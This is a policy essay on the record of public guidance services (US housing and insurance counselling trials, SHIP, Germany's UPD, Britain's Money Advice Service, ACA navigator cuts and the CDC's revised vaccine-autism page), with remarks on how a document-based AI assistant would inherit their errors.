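Larger trials of more general guidance have been disappointing. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers for the US housing department, HUD, enrolled 5,854 people who had asked one of three national lenders about a mortgage, and randomly offered more than half of them free education and counselling for first-time buyers. The full course took six to eight hours, plus an hour with a counsellor. *At-A-Glance Six-Year Findings from HUD's First-Time Homebuyer Education & Counseling Demonstration* (Peck, Moulton and colleagues, 2021) found no overall effect on serious mortgage arrears, average credit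 scores or the share of people who bought a home. People who received the offer were a little more confident that they could find the information they needed (72% against 68%). They also had about $4,700 more in savings and $500 less credit card debt, but $1,500 more student debt.

A follow-up during the pandemic, Peck, Moulton and colleagues' *The HUD First-Time Homebuyer Education and Counseling Demonstration* (2024), found that people who had been offered the education and counseling were more likely to refinance and less likely to need temporary relief from mortgage payments. The offer still had no overall effect on serious arrears or credit scores, although arrears were lower among people aged 29 or younger.

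These results measure the effect of offering counselling, and 45% of the people offered it never used it. The effect on people who did use it could therefore be almost twice as large, but a credit score difference of one or two points would still be very small if doubled.

Bob Emploi, a French website that gave unemployed people automated, personalised job-search advice, is closer to an AI assistant. A non-profit ran it using data from the public employment agency. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment*, randomly encouraged 56% of 212,277 job seekers to use it, which raised use by 27 percentage points. Users felt more supported and slightly changed how they searched, but they did not find work sooner or get better jobs over the next 18 months. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects, and the result was the same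 in every subgroup the researchers examined. They suggest that such platforms may need to recommend specific jobs as well as coach people.

Their suggestion fits the drug-plan trials, in which naming a better option worked better than explaining how to look for one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a Medicare member can switch plans with a phone call, while a job seeker needs an employer to hire them. Guidance may also be valuable when it doesn't change what someone does, for example if it reassures them that their plan is sound. In a survey, that person would look the same as someone who had ignored the guidance.

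Publicly funded help with enrolling in health insurance has a similar record. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, on how the Congressional Budget Office projects insurance coverage, concludes that such help has "a very small effect on take-up", though one study found that cuts to navigator grants reduced enrolment among low-income households. J-PAL's *The effect of nudges on health insurance take-up in the United States* (2023), a summary of American outreach trials, is more positive. It describes the gains as small but notable and finds cheap mass campaigns especially good value.

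### Facts that are local and keep changing

Many of the SHIP counsellors' incorrect answers were about a particular plan, and others were about the rules that apply when Medicare overlaps with Medicaid or an employer's insurance. Both are hard to memorise. An average area has 11 stand-alone drug plans (MedPAC, 2026) in addition to its Medicare Advantage plans, and all of these plans differ in their charges, benefits and covered drugs.

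The facts also change every year. Between 2024 and 2025, 2.9 million people lost their drug-plan insurer because it left the market, according to researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group. SHIP's office in Washington State, SHIBA (2025), had to teach its counsellors that in 2026 some plans would offer extras such as food credits only to people with certain chronic illnesses. A counsellor who knew only the 2025 rules would have given some clients wrong answers a few months later.

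Garrido, Biko and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 SHIP staff for *Access to insurance navigation support through the State Health Insurance Assistance Program*. Staff said that volunteers often quit during training because there was so much to learn. One recruit, an operations manager, did very well in the video training, sat in on some sessions and then decided he could not do it. Many staff wanted more training on Medicaid.

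SHIP offices have a local advantage. Staff told Tabor and colleagues that they know the nearby pharmacies and doctors' networks, and what health coverage local employers offer retirees. The mystery shoppers did not ask about local employers, so the study did not test that knowledge.

An AI assistant that answers from official documents should be able to fix several of these problems. It would answer at any hour, so there would be no unreturned calls. It could also cover every part of a standard question each time, which should make many incomplete answers complete. A generalist with a good tool can look things up well when the data are sound. In December 2006, researchers working with Kling and colleagues called Medicare's national helpline 12 times, and the staff consistently entered the caller's medicines into the comparison tool and found a cheap plan.

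Medicare's comparison site now includes the plans' own directories of doctors, and Tabor and colleagues warn that errors in them could lead people to choose a plan that does not include all their doctors. An assistant that draws on the same directories would repeat those errors, probably clearly and confidently. A test like the SHIP study would miss them, because the researchers checked answers against public information about plans and doctors. An assistant that repeated a mistaken directory entry would get full marks, while a counsellor who told the client to ring the plan would get none. A proper test would involve ringing the doctors to check the assistant's answers.

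Official documents also don't help much with questions that users never ask. One SHIP counsellor told Garrido and colleagues that clients do not come in asking about special plans; the counsellor raises the subject because "I can see that they might be eligible". An assistant that retrieves documents based on the user's question could have a perfect description of these plans and never mention them. It would need instructions to ask about income and Medicaid before explaining the options, as a good counsellor does.

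The trials suggest that an assistant that only explains options will make people feel better informed but change few of their decisions. An assistant that recommends a plan, as the companies that answered Medicare's 2026 request might propose, would probably change more decisions. Its mistakes would also matter more, because people who follow a recommendation based on a faulty directory could lose access to their doctor.

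## How does industry gain a hold on a guidance service?

Guidance can also fail people when firms with a stake in the answers gain some control over the service. Germans have argued for more than ten years about such control over the UPD, the national patient advice service. Health insurers have always paid for the UPD, but it has changed hands twice since 2015. Britain offers a useful comparison in the Money Advice Service, which ministers abolished after complaints from the firms that funded it.

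### The UPD under patient groups

Germany began funding independent patient advice as a pilot scheme in 2000. Advice centres already existed, but some were not open about who backed them, and parliament wanted to strengthen organisations committed to neutrality. This history comes from *Unabhängige Patientenberatung Deutschland (UPD)* (2021), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. In 2011 the UPD became a regular service with five years of funding. Three non-profit bodies owned it: the VdK, a social-welfare association; the vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations; and a network of patient advice centres.

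The law is meant to keep the service's funding from affecting its advice. The national association of statutory health insurers pays for the service by charging each insurer in proportion to its membership. The association may not influence the content or amount of advice, and it may fund only organisations that can prove their neutrality and independence. This matters because many callers are in dispute with an insurer about what it should pay for.

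The old UPD seems to have been good but too small. It advised a little over 80,000 people a year through 21 local offices and a national phone line, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Abhängige Patientenberatung* (2016). DocCheck's *Patientenberatung Nummer macht Kummer* reported that researchers at the IGES Institute rated its quality highly, but found that callers had to dial 2.5 times on average to get through. Hoping for more consultations, Parliament raised yearly funding from €5.2 million to €9 million starting in 2016 and extended the funding period to seven years. The insurers' association put the contract out to tender.

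### The award to Sanvartis

The winner was Sanvartis, a company that ran a medical call centre and worked for health insurers. Its owner, the Vendus group, provided marketing, sales and communication services in the health market.

The UPD's advisory board, which includes academics, patient organisations and ministry officials, wanted independence and neutrality to make up at least half of each bidder's score in the tender. Karl-Josef Laumann, then the government's commissioner for patients, refused and only raised the weight from 10% to 15%, according to a statement by Professor Raimund Geene on the Bundestag's website. At 15%, a bidder could score badly on independence and still win.

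Four professors on the board wrote to the health minister that choosing Sanvartis was a mistake. They called the company's presentation professionally unacceptable, according to the Bundestag's *Zur Kritik am Vergabeverfahren der Unabhängigen Patientenberatung*. Two board members, Marie-Luise Dierks and Rolf Rosenbrock, gave up their seats after the award, according to DocCheck's *Patientenberatung Laumanns Lippenbekenntnisse*.

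The government also had a reasonable case for choosing Sanvartis. The company promised 220,000 consultations a year, nearly three times the old number, and advice vans for rural areas. The federal health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium, 2015) announced that an auditor would monitor the service's independence and that the advisory board would be able to give the new UPD instructions. The federal procurement tribunal reviewed and upheld the award.

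The tribunal took the law to require professional independence, which roughly means that counsellors can judge each case on its merits. The Hamburg consumer centre, which belongs to the federation that had just lost the contract, argued that the service must also be independent of the insurers who pay for it. Taken literally, that would have ruled out the old UPD as well, since the same insurers paid for it. A narrower and stronger objection is that Sanvartis had other contracts with insurers that it could lose, whereas the old UPD's owners existed to represent patients and consumers. Sanvartis's managers would have known not to annoy those insurers without being told.

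### A non-profit with a commercial parent

Sanvartis set up a non-profit subsidiary to give the advice and sold it call-centre software, databases, IT support and help with recruitment and accounts. One of the former owners alleged that the licences alone cost about €1.8 million a year, a fifth of the budget, whereas the old UPD had spent under €50,000. The government neither confirmed nor denied the figure in *Mögliche Konsequenzen aus dem Verkauf der Unabhängigen Patientenberatung Deutschland UPD* (Bundesregierung, 2018), its answer to questions from opposition members of parliament. It replied that all these services had been part of the winning bid and that the tribunal had seen no sign of excessive fees. A year earlier it had withheld the figures as business secrets, so outsiders could not check either claim.

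In 2018 Vendus sold the Sanvartis group to a holding company that also owns Careforce. According to the members who asked the questions, Careforce mainly recruits and trains sales representatives for drug manufacturers. The government answered that it had no legal means of stopping the sale. The contract was between the insurers' association and Sanvartis, and both still existed. The competition authority cleared the sale, but it considered only competition. When the members asked whether Careforce's experience would have been enough to win the tender, the government replied that the new owner's experience was not relevant.

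The government's legal reading may well be correct, but it oddly meant that Sanvartis's independence, which was assessed during the tender, did not have to be reassessed when the company changed owners.

### What the auditors and testers found

The auditor, a consultancy called gsub, started in September 2016, eight months after the new service opened. It read contracts that might involve a conflict of interest, went through complaints, attended management meetings and training, and listened in on consultations. It checked whether counsellors steered callers to particular providers or insurers, recommended specific medicines, named manufacturers or told callers what to do. By mid-2018, neither gsub nor Prognos, the research firm that evaluated the service, had found a breach of neutrality.

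An auditor with that access would probably have caught a counsellor who was pushing a brand, so these findings are useful evidence on that point. They are weaker evidence about omissions. If an insurer refuses to pay for someone's rehabilitation, and the counsellor explains the rules correctly but never mentions that the patient can appeal, nothing in that call would match the auditor's list. Counsellors may also have known when the auditor was listening.

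The Federal Audit Office, which checks public spending, was more critical in June 2020. Its report is confidential, so the Bundestag's research service relied on an account in the medical newspaper *Ärzte Zeitung*. The auditors found no explicit breach of neutrality, but they judged that the UPD depended on Sanvartis and its sister companies for money, organisation and some of its staff, and that this could create the impression that its advice was not independent. They also saw clear signs that the payments to the company were generous. The UPD and the health ministry rejected most of the findings.

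The auditors also found that there were a third more consultations in 2019 than in 2015, but still fewer than 60% of the number in Sanvartis's bid, which would put the 2019 total below 132,000. The ministry replied that the bid had contained targets, not binding promises. Sanvartis had little reason to try harder, since it received about €9 million a year however many people it advised.

Whether the public got worse value depends partly on how much funding the UPD received in 2015. If funding rose from €5.2 million to €9 million, each consultation cost about 30% more in 2019 than in 2015. However, *Mängel bei Erreichbarkeit und Qualität* (2016), a report in the dentists' magazine *DFZ*, puts the 2015 funding at €7.06 million, which would mean the cost per consultation fell by about 4%. Unlike the old UPD, the new one counted a person several times if they called about several problems or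 called again about the same one, so the cost per person advised probably rose whichever figure is right.

The quality of the advice was a separate problem. In September 2018 the six academics on the advisory board, the Beirat der Unabhängigen Patientenberatung Deutschland (2018), wrote to the patient commissioner that the UPD was not delivering what its contract promised. They cited the auditor's observations and mystery shopping, and gave examples from the UPD's website:

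- A page on cancer screening told men that the earlier doctors find a cancer, the better the chance of a cure, and did not discuss the harms of screening.
- A page on heart bypass surgery left out what a patient would need to choose between a bypass, a stent and neither, although a national guideline already contained a good decision aid for exactly that choice.
- Pages on treatments that patients pay for themselves, such as bioresonance and ozone therapy, described the method at length, with some errors, and at best noted briefly that there was no evidence for it.

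The UPD took the pages down. In 2019 Prognos reported that its test callers mostly reached counsellors who communicated well, but that the advice needed to be more accurate, more complete and better grounded in evidence. Prognos attributed much of these shortcomings to high staff turnover, which the contract's time limit made worse.

Influence from Sanvartis's clients does not explain these errors very well. Insurers pay for screening and heart surgery, so pages that encouraged both uncritically would tend to cost them money. Pages that did not criticise self-paid treatments enough would mostly help the doctors who sell them. Carelessness seems a better explanation, and the academics complained of poor quality but did not allege bias. Sanvartis's commercial ties could still have affected the advice in ways that nobody tested.

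### The foundation that insurers pay for

BZB's *Späte Einsicht* (2022), an article in a Bavarian dentists' magazine, reports that even Thorben Krumwiede, manager of the Sanvartis-owned UPD, was by then proposing a non-profit foundation to prevent possible outside influence. In March 2023 the governing parties passed a law to create the foundation. Few people would have noticed the change, since in a 2021 survey for the consumer federation 87% had never heard of the UPD and 2% had used it.

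The law settled who owns the service, but the insurers' role remained in dispute. Insurers must pay the foundation €15 million a year, and their association had to set it up and draft its statutes with the health ministry's agreement. The consumer federation vzbv objected to both in *Stiftung UPD benötigt arbeitsfähige Strukturen* (2023). It wanted taxpayers to fund the service, partly because so much of the UPD's work had concerned disputes with insurers and partly because the service is also open to uninsured people. According to an opposition motion, practically every association at the parliamentary hearing preferred tax funding.

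Krumwiede preferred the idea of the foundation to the result. According to BZB's *Wird die UPD jetzt wirklich unabhängig?* (2023), he said that the insurers' association had secured extensive influence over the foundation's budget and staffing and would be able to affect the content of its work. The opposition complained that the statutes concentrated on health insurance law and so practically excluded questions about long-term care. Krumwiede was not a neutral witness, since he was about to lose the service he ran and his company had its own ties to insurers. But he had read the statutes, and the consumer federation, which had opposed his company for years, shared his concern.

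Patient organisations, however, have seats on the foundation's supervisory council and propose the members of its executive board, and the patient commissioner chairs the council. Graffmann-Weschke and Arndt, who run the foundation, write in *Ein Neustart für die unabhängige Patientenberatung* (2025) that it advises solely in the interest of the people who call. The critics objected before the foundation had advised anyone, so they could judge only its rules. Its advice deserves testing, because the largest single topic, at about 22% of consultations, is what health insurers must pay for.

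The handover itself did harm by leaving Germany without a national patient advice service for about five months. The old UPD was due to switch off its phone line and close its offices at the start of December 2023, and the foundation began advising people in May 2024.

| | 2011–2015 | 2016–2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Patient and consumer groups | A subsidiary of Sanvartis | A foundation |
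| Who paid | Health insurers | Health insurers | Health insurers |
| Funding per year | €5.2 million (€7.06 million in 2015, by another account) | €9 million | €15 million |
| People advised | Just over 80,000 a year | A third more consultations in 2019 than in 2015, counted more generously | About 900 a week in early 2025 |

At 900 people a week, the foundation would reach about 47,000 a year, well below what the patient groups reached with less money. It was still opening offices and hiring, so it may soon compare better.

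### Britain's Money Advice Service

Parliament set up the Money Advice Service in 2010 to improve people's understanding of money. An earlier review had proposed that the government and the financial industry split the cost equally, but a levy on regulated firms covered all of it. The budget was £80.8 million in 2012–13, according to the National Audit Office's *Helping consumers to manage their money* (2013). The service paid charities and others to advise people in debt, and it gave general money guidance, almost entirely through its own website.

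The firms complained about the cost and about having no say in it. Bodies with no commercial interest also criticised the service. The National Audit Office questioned the value of the money guidance, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee considered recommending abolition before calling for an independent review, according to Best Advice's *Calls for major reform of Money Advice Service*. The Treasury chose Christine Farnish to lead the review. She had been chief executive of the National Association of Pension Funds, according to Professional Adviser's *Review demands MAS slashes budget and listens more to levy payers*.

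In HM Treasury's *Review of the Money Advice Service* (2015), Farnish harshly criticised the service's website, which had cost over £100 million to develop and promote. The service expected 20 million contacts that year, but Farnish estimated that only about 4.6 million would last a minute or more. MoneySavingExpert, a commercial site, had a comparable figure of 120 million contacts. The service estimated that its users would take between 7 and 10 million actions to improve their finances. However, it had surveyed unusually keen users and could not show how many would have acted anyway. In four years it had never surveyed a random sample of its users to see whether they behaved differently afterwards.

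Farnish also compared the website with 12 others, counting how many of the same 24 topics each one covered. MoneySavingExpert covered all 24, and Barclays, a bank, covered half. She concluded that the service should shrink its website, mostly send people elsewhere and run a telephone helpline, and that its money-guidance budget could roughly halve from £43 million. She thought debt advice was working well and should grow. She wrote that the levy payers had no "meaningful voice" in how the service spent their money, and suggested putting one or two senior industry figures on its board.

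She finished the report in December 2014, but the Treasury did not publish it until March. Kubiak (2015), in *'Cowardly' Treasury buries independent report into Money Advice Service*, accused the Treasury of holding it back, probably to avoid a backlash before the election. Kubiak was writing for MoneySavingExpert, which competed with the service for visitors.

The government at first kept the Money Advice Service but told it to stop duplicating other sources and to report back in the autumn with plans for reform, according to HM Treasury's *The government's response to the independent review of the Money Advice Service* (2015). In the March 2016 Budget, ministers announced a new money guidance body that would eventually replace the service, as its *Annual report 2016* (2016) records. They planned one body for pensions and a slimmer one for money guidance. Parliament instead passed the Financial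 Guidance and Claims Act 2018, which merged the Money Advice Service, Pension Wise and the Pensions Advisory Service into a single organisation, now called the Money and Pensions Service.

### Capture or fair criticism?

The industry welcomed the abolition of the Money Advice Service. In Financial Reporter's *Government to scrap Money Advice Service*, the head of a mortgage brokers' association called it "probably justified" because the service kept duplicating other people's work. A director at the pension company Aegon argued that firms had a more natural connection with their customers than public bodies did. Four of the seven members of Farnish's advisory panel came from the industry: one each from Barclays, the insurer Legal & General, the fund managers' trade association and a financial advice firm.

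The main weakness in Farnish's argument is that it treats other websites as substitutes for a public one. Her scoring recorded whether a site had a page on a topic, not whether the page favoured the site's own products. She argued that impartial, government-backed information was helpful but not essential, because people could learn from whatever sources they already used: "The best should not be the enemy of the good." She made an exception for pensions, where she thought insurers could profit if customers accepted whatever their provider offered. The same worry surely applies to some mortgages and investments.

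However, her finding on duplication holds even if the banks are left out, because Citizens Advice, a charity with nothing to sell, covered 23 of the 24 topics. The finding that the service could not show any effect does not depend on the comparison. A public body that had spent £208.9 million on money guidance in four years should have been able to produce better evidence than a survey of its most enthusiastic users.

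The firms' praise for debt advice is harder to interpret. The same levy paid for debt advice and for a website that taught customers to shop around, so their support for debt advice suggests that they objected to waste and did not simply want a smaller bill. But lenders gain directly when people in debt get advice. StepChange, a debt charity, estimated that creditors recovered or saved £82 million a year for £33.6 million of funding. The benefit to firms of the website is much less obvious. The levy payers' preferences therefore matched both the evidence on value and their own interests, and it is unclear from the outcome which mattered more.

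On balance this looks like fair criticism of poor value, though some of the critics also stood to gain. Nobody in the dispute produced an example of the service softening its guidance to please a firm, and a thoroughly captured service would probably have had fewer complaints from the industry. Firms also still pay a levy, now for the Money and Pensions Service. Firms did influence how large the service was and which jobs it did, and a service can lose a useful job this way even if every page it publishes is impartial.

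### Five routes of influence

In the two cases, an industry could influence a guidance service in at least five ways: through the service's owner, contract, levy, staff or content. Each would leave different evidence.

An owner with other customers has a reason to protect them. The UPD's connection to Sanvartis's clients proves that this motive existed, but not that it affected advice. Showing that would require sorting the errors in test calls by who gained from them. If counsellors' mistakes about whether an insurer had to pay favoured the insurer much more often than the caller, that would be good evidence of bias, while errors in both directions would suggest poor training. Testers could also have compared counsellors' answers to the same questions about medicines before and after the 2018 sale. The published accounts report how accurate the counsellors were, but not whom their mistakes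 favoured.

A funder can influence a service through its contract without giving orders. The insurers' association could not tell counsellors what to say, but it ran the tender that decided who employed them, so both Sanvartis and the patient groups had a reason not to upset it if they hoped to win the next one. The evidence is in documents that record how much independence counted in the scoring, what the operator paid its parent company, whether a sale triggered a new review, and whether the funder ever used its right to terminate. In the UPD's case, the government withheld some of these figures and the Federal Audit Office's report stayed confidential, so the public had to rely on allegations and newspaper accounts. A government that buys an AI assistant from a company would face the same problem if another firm bought the company halfway through the contract.

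Levy payers have the least direct route to influence, since they can neither choose the service's operator nor approve its pages. They can complain about cost, and a regulator or minister may respond by cutting the work they dislike most. Evidence of this would be cuts that don't match evaluations, such as a programme that helped people compare charges losing its funding despite good results. The Money Advice Service case doesn't show whether levy payers influenced the cuts, because the work that lost its funding also had the weakest results.

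A service can take on an industry's habits and assumptions through the staff it hires, and it can lose experience when staff leave. When Sanvartis took over, the 21 local offices closed and their staff lost their jobs, including counsellors with years of practice in disputes with insurers. That could have weakened the UPD's help against insurers even if nobody intended it. Useful evidence would include where managers and counsellors worked before and afterwards, which of them also worked for the parent company, and whether the funder had a veto over appointments. Krumwiede's claim about the foundation's staffing concerns such a veto, and anyone with the foundation's statutes and the minutes of its council could check it.

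Industry influence is probably hardest to notice when it comes through a service's content. The UPD's counsellors used databases that Sanvartis supplied, and Prognos found that some of the health information gave no sources. To trace influence, an outsider would need each page's sources, author and earlier versions, and could then compare the text with independent guidelines, as the academics did with the page on heart bypasses.

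This route matters most for an AI assistant that answers from a fixed set of documents. An experienced counsellor who read the page on ozone therapy might have known better and warned the caller, but an assistant that retrieved it would probably have repeated its long description and brief note about evidence to everyone who asked.

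## How do governments bend or starve a guidance service?

Governments set the budgets of guidance services and often publish the information that counsellors rely on. They can therefore starve a service by cutting its funding, or bend it by changing what it tells people. Both have happened recently in the United States, where officials usually gave reasons worth considering.

### The first navigator cuts

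In states that don't run their own Affordable Care Act marketplace, CMS gives grants to charities, community groups and similar organisations to employ navigators, who help people enrol in health insurance. The money comes from a fee on insurers, who pass it on in their premiums.

In May 2017, a few months into Donald Trump's first term, CMS invited navigator organisations to bid for $60 million. They submitted work plans and budgets in June and expected their awards on 1 September. On 31 August CMS announced that the total would be $37 million, down from $63 million the year before. In 2018 it cut the total to $10 million and kept it there for two more years. *Information Gaps and Health Insurance Enrollment* (Myerson and Li, 2022), the source for this timeline, also cites a survey of 40 navigator programmes after the first cut, in which 89% expected to lose staff and 54% expected to scale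 back help for people who spoke little or no English.

The administration said that it had based each organisation's cut on how many people the organisation had enrolled. CMS did not publish the data, and navigators said that the marketplace system had failed to record many of their enrolments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, largely supported the navigators. According to GAO's *Health Insurance Exchanges*, the health department (HHS), which includes CMS, allocated the money using data that it had called unreliable in December 2016. GAO attributed the cut to "a shift in administration priorities". CBPP, a Washington think tank, points out that HHS had previously also counted outreach events and everyone who received any kind of help. HHS later based the grants mainly on how many eligible people in each state were still uninsured.

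Enrolment through the federal website fell by 5% for 2018, from 9.2 million people to 8.7 million, but the navigator cut was only one possible cause. Enrolment had been falling since 2016, premiums had risen sharply, and HHS had cut its advertising budget from $100 million to $10 million.

To separate the navigators' effect from other factors, Myerson and Li compared counties within the same state. Before the cuts, some counties had only navigator organisations that covered the whole state. Others also had a local one, such as the YWCA in Pittsburgh, and stood to lose more from the cuts. By 2019, marketplace coverage had fallen by an estimated 1.3% more in the counties with local organisations, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.7% fall to a 0.1% rise. The share of people with any insurance had fallen by an estimated 0.8 percentage points more, and that interval also included zero.

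The losses were clearer for particular groups. Total coverage fell significantly among adults with low incomes, adults under 45, Hispanic adults and people who spoke a language other than English at home. Testing many groups will produce some effects by chance, but these look real because they are largely in the groups navigators set out to help. Myerson said in the UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Affordable Care Act navigator program boosted insurance enrollment in underserved communities* that many programmes had named the same communities in their grant proposals. The study may also understate the damage, because it compares counties within a state and so cannot detect losses that every county shared when the statewide organisations shrank.

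In a national survey that Myerson and Li cite, clients of publicly funded helpers were more likely than clients of commercial brokers to be uninsured, have a low income, speak limited English and lack internet at home. Even so, in 2018 CMS stopped requiring navigators to offer in-person help in every county they served, allowing help by phone or online instead. An AI assistant offered as a cheap replacement for navigators would have the same difficulty reaching people who are not online.

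### The case against navigators in 2025

The Biden administration restored the money in 2021, and by the 2024 plan year navigators were receiving $98 million. In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, CMS (2025) cut the programme to $10 million again. This time it published its figures and a detailed argument.

| Plan year | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator funding | $10 million | $98 million |
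| People enrolled by navigators | about 47,000 | 92,000 |
| Share of all enrolments on the federal marketplaces | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Cost per enrolment | $211 | $1,061 |
| People helped after enrolling | about 205,000 | about 86,000 |

The 47,000 is calculated from CMS's cost per enrolment and is not CMS's own figure. It makes the government's case look even stronger, because an extra $88 million bought only about 45,000 more enrolments, at nearly $2,000 each. Twelve of the 56 organisations spent more than $3,000 per enrolment. CMS expected to save $360 million over four years and said this would lower premiums, especially for people who pay the full price.

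The effect on premiums would be tiny. If 92,000 people are 0.6% of enrolments, the marketplaces had about 15 million customers, so $88 million a year is about $6 per customer.

A better objection is that CMS's calculation leaves out 292,000 Medicaid enrolments, as KFF's *A 90% Cut to the ACA Navigator Program* (2025) notes. Including them lowers the cost to about $255 per enrolment. This does not settle the matter, because a fair comparison would also need the Medicaid figure for 2019, and the fall in help after enrolment still looks bad for the navigators. But a calculation that omits three quarters of the people a service enrolled is a poor basis for cutting it by 90%.

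Cost per enrolment is also an odd measure for a service that Congress created to give "fair and impartial" information. A navigator who helps someone see that their employer's plan is better than anything on the marketplace has done the job well but adds no enrolments. Judging navigators by sign-ups gives them an incentive to enrol people, similar to an insurance agent's but weaker.

Nobody appears to have measured what the 2025 cut did to coverage. Navigators lost about 90% of their federal money in more than two dozen states, according to Tradeoffs' *The Quiet Cuts Making ACA Enrollment Harder* (2025), and one still working that autumn called the enrolment season "chaotic". Premiums rose at the same time, so a simple count of enrolments would again be hard to interpret. A study like Myerson and Li's could work, with states that run their own marketplaces as a further comparison. Pennsylvania,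 for example, was shielded from the cut because it had moved to its own marketplace after a unanimous vote in its legislature in 2019, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Federal Funding for Navigator Programs Cut*.

### The slow decline of SHIP

Discretionary funding for SHIP, the Medicare counselling programme, has shrunk without a dramatic announcement. Congress decides this funding each year. According to Tabor and colleagues, it fell by 26% after inflation between 2008 and 2025, while the number of people on Medicare grew by about 53%, so the funding per Medicare member fell by about half. The 26% excludes SHIP's mandatory federal funding and its state and local money.

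Between 2015 and 2025, federal appropriations for SHIP rose by $3 million, or 6%, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *AARP Examines the Importance of State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*. Over the same period, Medicare membership grew by 15 million, or 25%, and counselling sessions became nearly 20% longer, at 33 minutes, as choosing coverage became more complicated. If the same share of members sought help in both years, counsellors needed about 50% more hours in 2025. The SHIP office that closed its appointment book three weeks into the 2025 season did not have enough counselling hours.

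A sudden cut on this scale would have needed an announcement and some argument, as the navigator cuts did. Congress made this cut slowly, by passing a similar sum every year, so there is no stated argument for anyone to check. The Medicare Rights Center and the older people's organisation AARP want Congress to raise the funding. Agents on commission benefit from the decline, because people who cannot get a SHIP appointment may go to them instead, but there is no evidence that agents caused the decline.

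### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Changing a service's content takes almost no money. For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. In August 2025, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) still said that "no links have been found" between vaccine ingredients and autism.

On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced its page *Autism and Vaccines*. The new version's first key point is that the agency's long-standing statement that vaccines do not cause autism was not based on evidence, because no study had excluded infant vaccines as a cause. The second is that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk, and explained in a footnote that the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair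 of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after Kennedy promised to leave such statements alone.

In *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website*, Swenson (2025) reported that Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had acknowledged the order in an interview with The New York Times. In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees at HHS had devised the change and told an employee in the acting director's office to make it. Specialists at two of the agency's centres had always been consulted before. This time nobody asked its developmental disability group, according to a coalition of current and former staff quoted by KFF Health News.

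Medical bodies condemned the new page at once. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries, which had found no link. Sean O'Leary, who heads the academy's infectious diseases committee, said that "we can no longer trust health-related information coming from our government". An HHS spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the change a "common-sense update" that fit the department's commitment to transparency and "gold standard science".

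The Data Quality Act requires federal agencies to publish objective information, and the department is right that the flat statement that vaccines do not cause autism goes a little further than the studies of individual vaccines. Four official reviews between 1991 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately.

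But researchers have tested the proposed ways vaccines could cause autism, including the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, aluminium additives and the number of vaccines given. They found no link each time, according to *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), by the fact-checking organisation FactCheck.org. No study can prove that something never happens, so the department's standard would also rule out calling any product safe.

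The new page is also far more lenient with evidence for a link between vaccines and autism. It plays down large studies of the measles vaccine because they are observational, yet its evidence for a possible link includes a 2014 study that only compared national trends in autism and aluminium exposure, which is a weaker kind of observational study. It also draws on a Danish study of more than 1.2 million children, which found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The page picks out one result from that study's supplementary figures, a higher risk of one autism-related diagnosis among children born in certain years. The researchers had made over 540 such secondary comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect.

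Cassidy called the new claims wrong in November 2025, but the page changed again only when the administration needed his support. At her confirmation hearing in July 2026, Erica Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director, accepted that there was "overwhelming evidence" against a link between vaccines and autism but would not commit to removing the page, according to ABC11's *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026). A week later the agency replaced the footnote about Cassidy with a note that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism" and left the rest of the page unchanged, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). Cassidy accepted this as a sign of good faith and backed Schwartz, though he said the remaining text would frighten some parents out of vaccinating their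 children. The Senate had confirmed her by mid-August. By then, Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

The July revision also left in a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys. Its publisher had retracted it in May because of "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

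### How an assistant would pass the change on

Suppose a health department had been running an AI assistant that answered only from official federal pages. When a parent asked whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant would have retrieved the CDC page on that question. Before 19 November, it would have replied that researchers had found no link. Once it had picked up the page's new text, it would have told every parent who asked that studies had not ruled out a link. This could have happened without anyone at the health department deciding on the change or knowing about it.

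Human counsellors would have slowed the change down. A nurse on a helpline might have noticed the overnight reversal and kept telling callers what the research shows. Public bodies can also object, as the Illinois Department of Public Health did the day after the change, when its *IDPH Statement on CDC Website Changes* (2025) called the new claims false. An assistant that could also draw on state health departments and medical societies would at least have had conflicting passages to report. One that could use only the CDC page could have checked it only against what the model had learned in training, which operators often tell models not to rely on.

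Retrieval could also make the page more misleading than it is on screen. The software usually splits documents into short passages, so an answer might include the claim that health authorities ignored studies but omit the heading that contradicts it. Another answer might include the heading without its asterisk, so two parents who asked the same question could get opposite answers. A parent who asked about hepatitis B could be told about the retracted study but not that it was retracted.

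If an assistant ignored sudden changes to official pages to guard against abuse, it would answer most questions worse. When a government raises a benefit or moves an enrolment deadline, users need the new rule on the day it takes effect. The assistant's operator therefore needs a way to tell ordinary policy changes from abuse.

### A test for legitimate direction

Elected governments are supposed to change public services. Voters may prefer lower premiums to more navigators, and a service whose budget nobody could cut would have little reason to spend it well. Officials can also get facts wrong, so a minister who spots an error on a public website should be able to have it corrected. A rule that treated every political decision about guidance as capture would put the service's unelected staff in charge.

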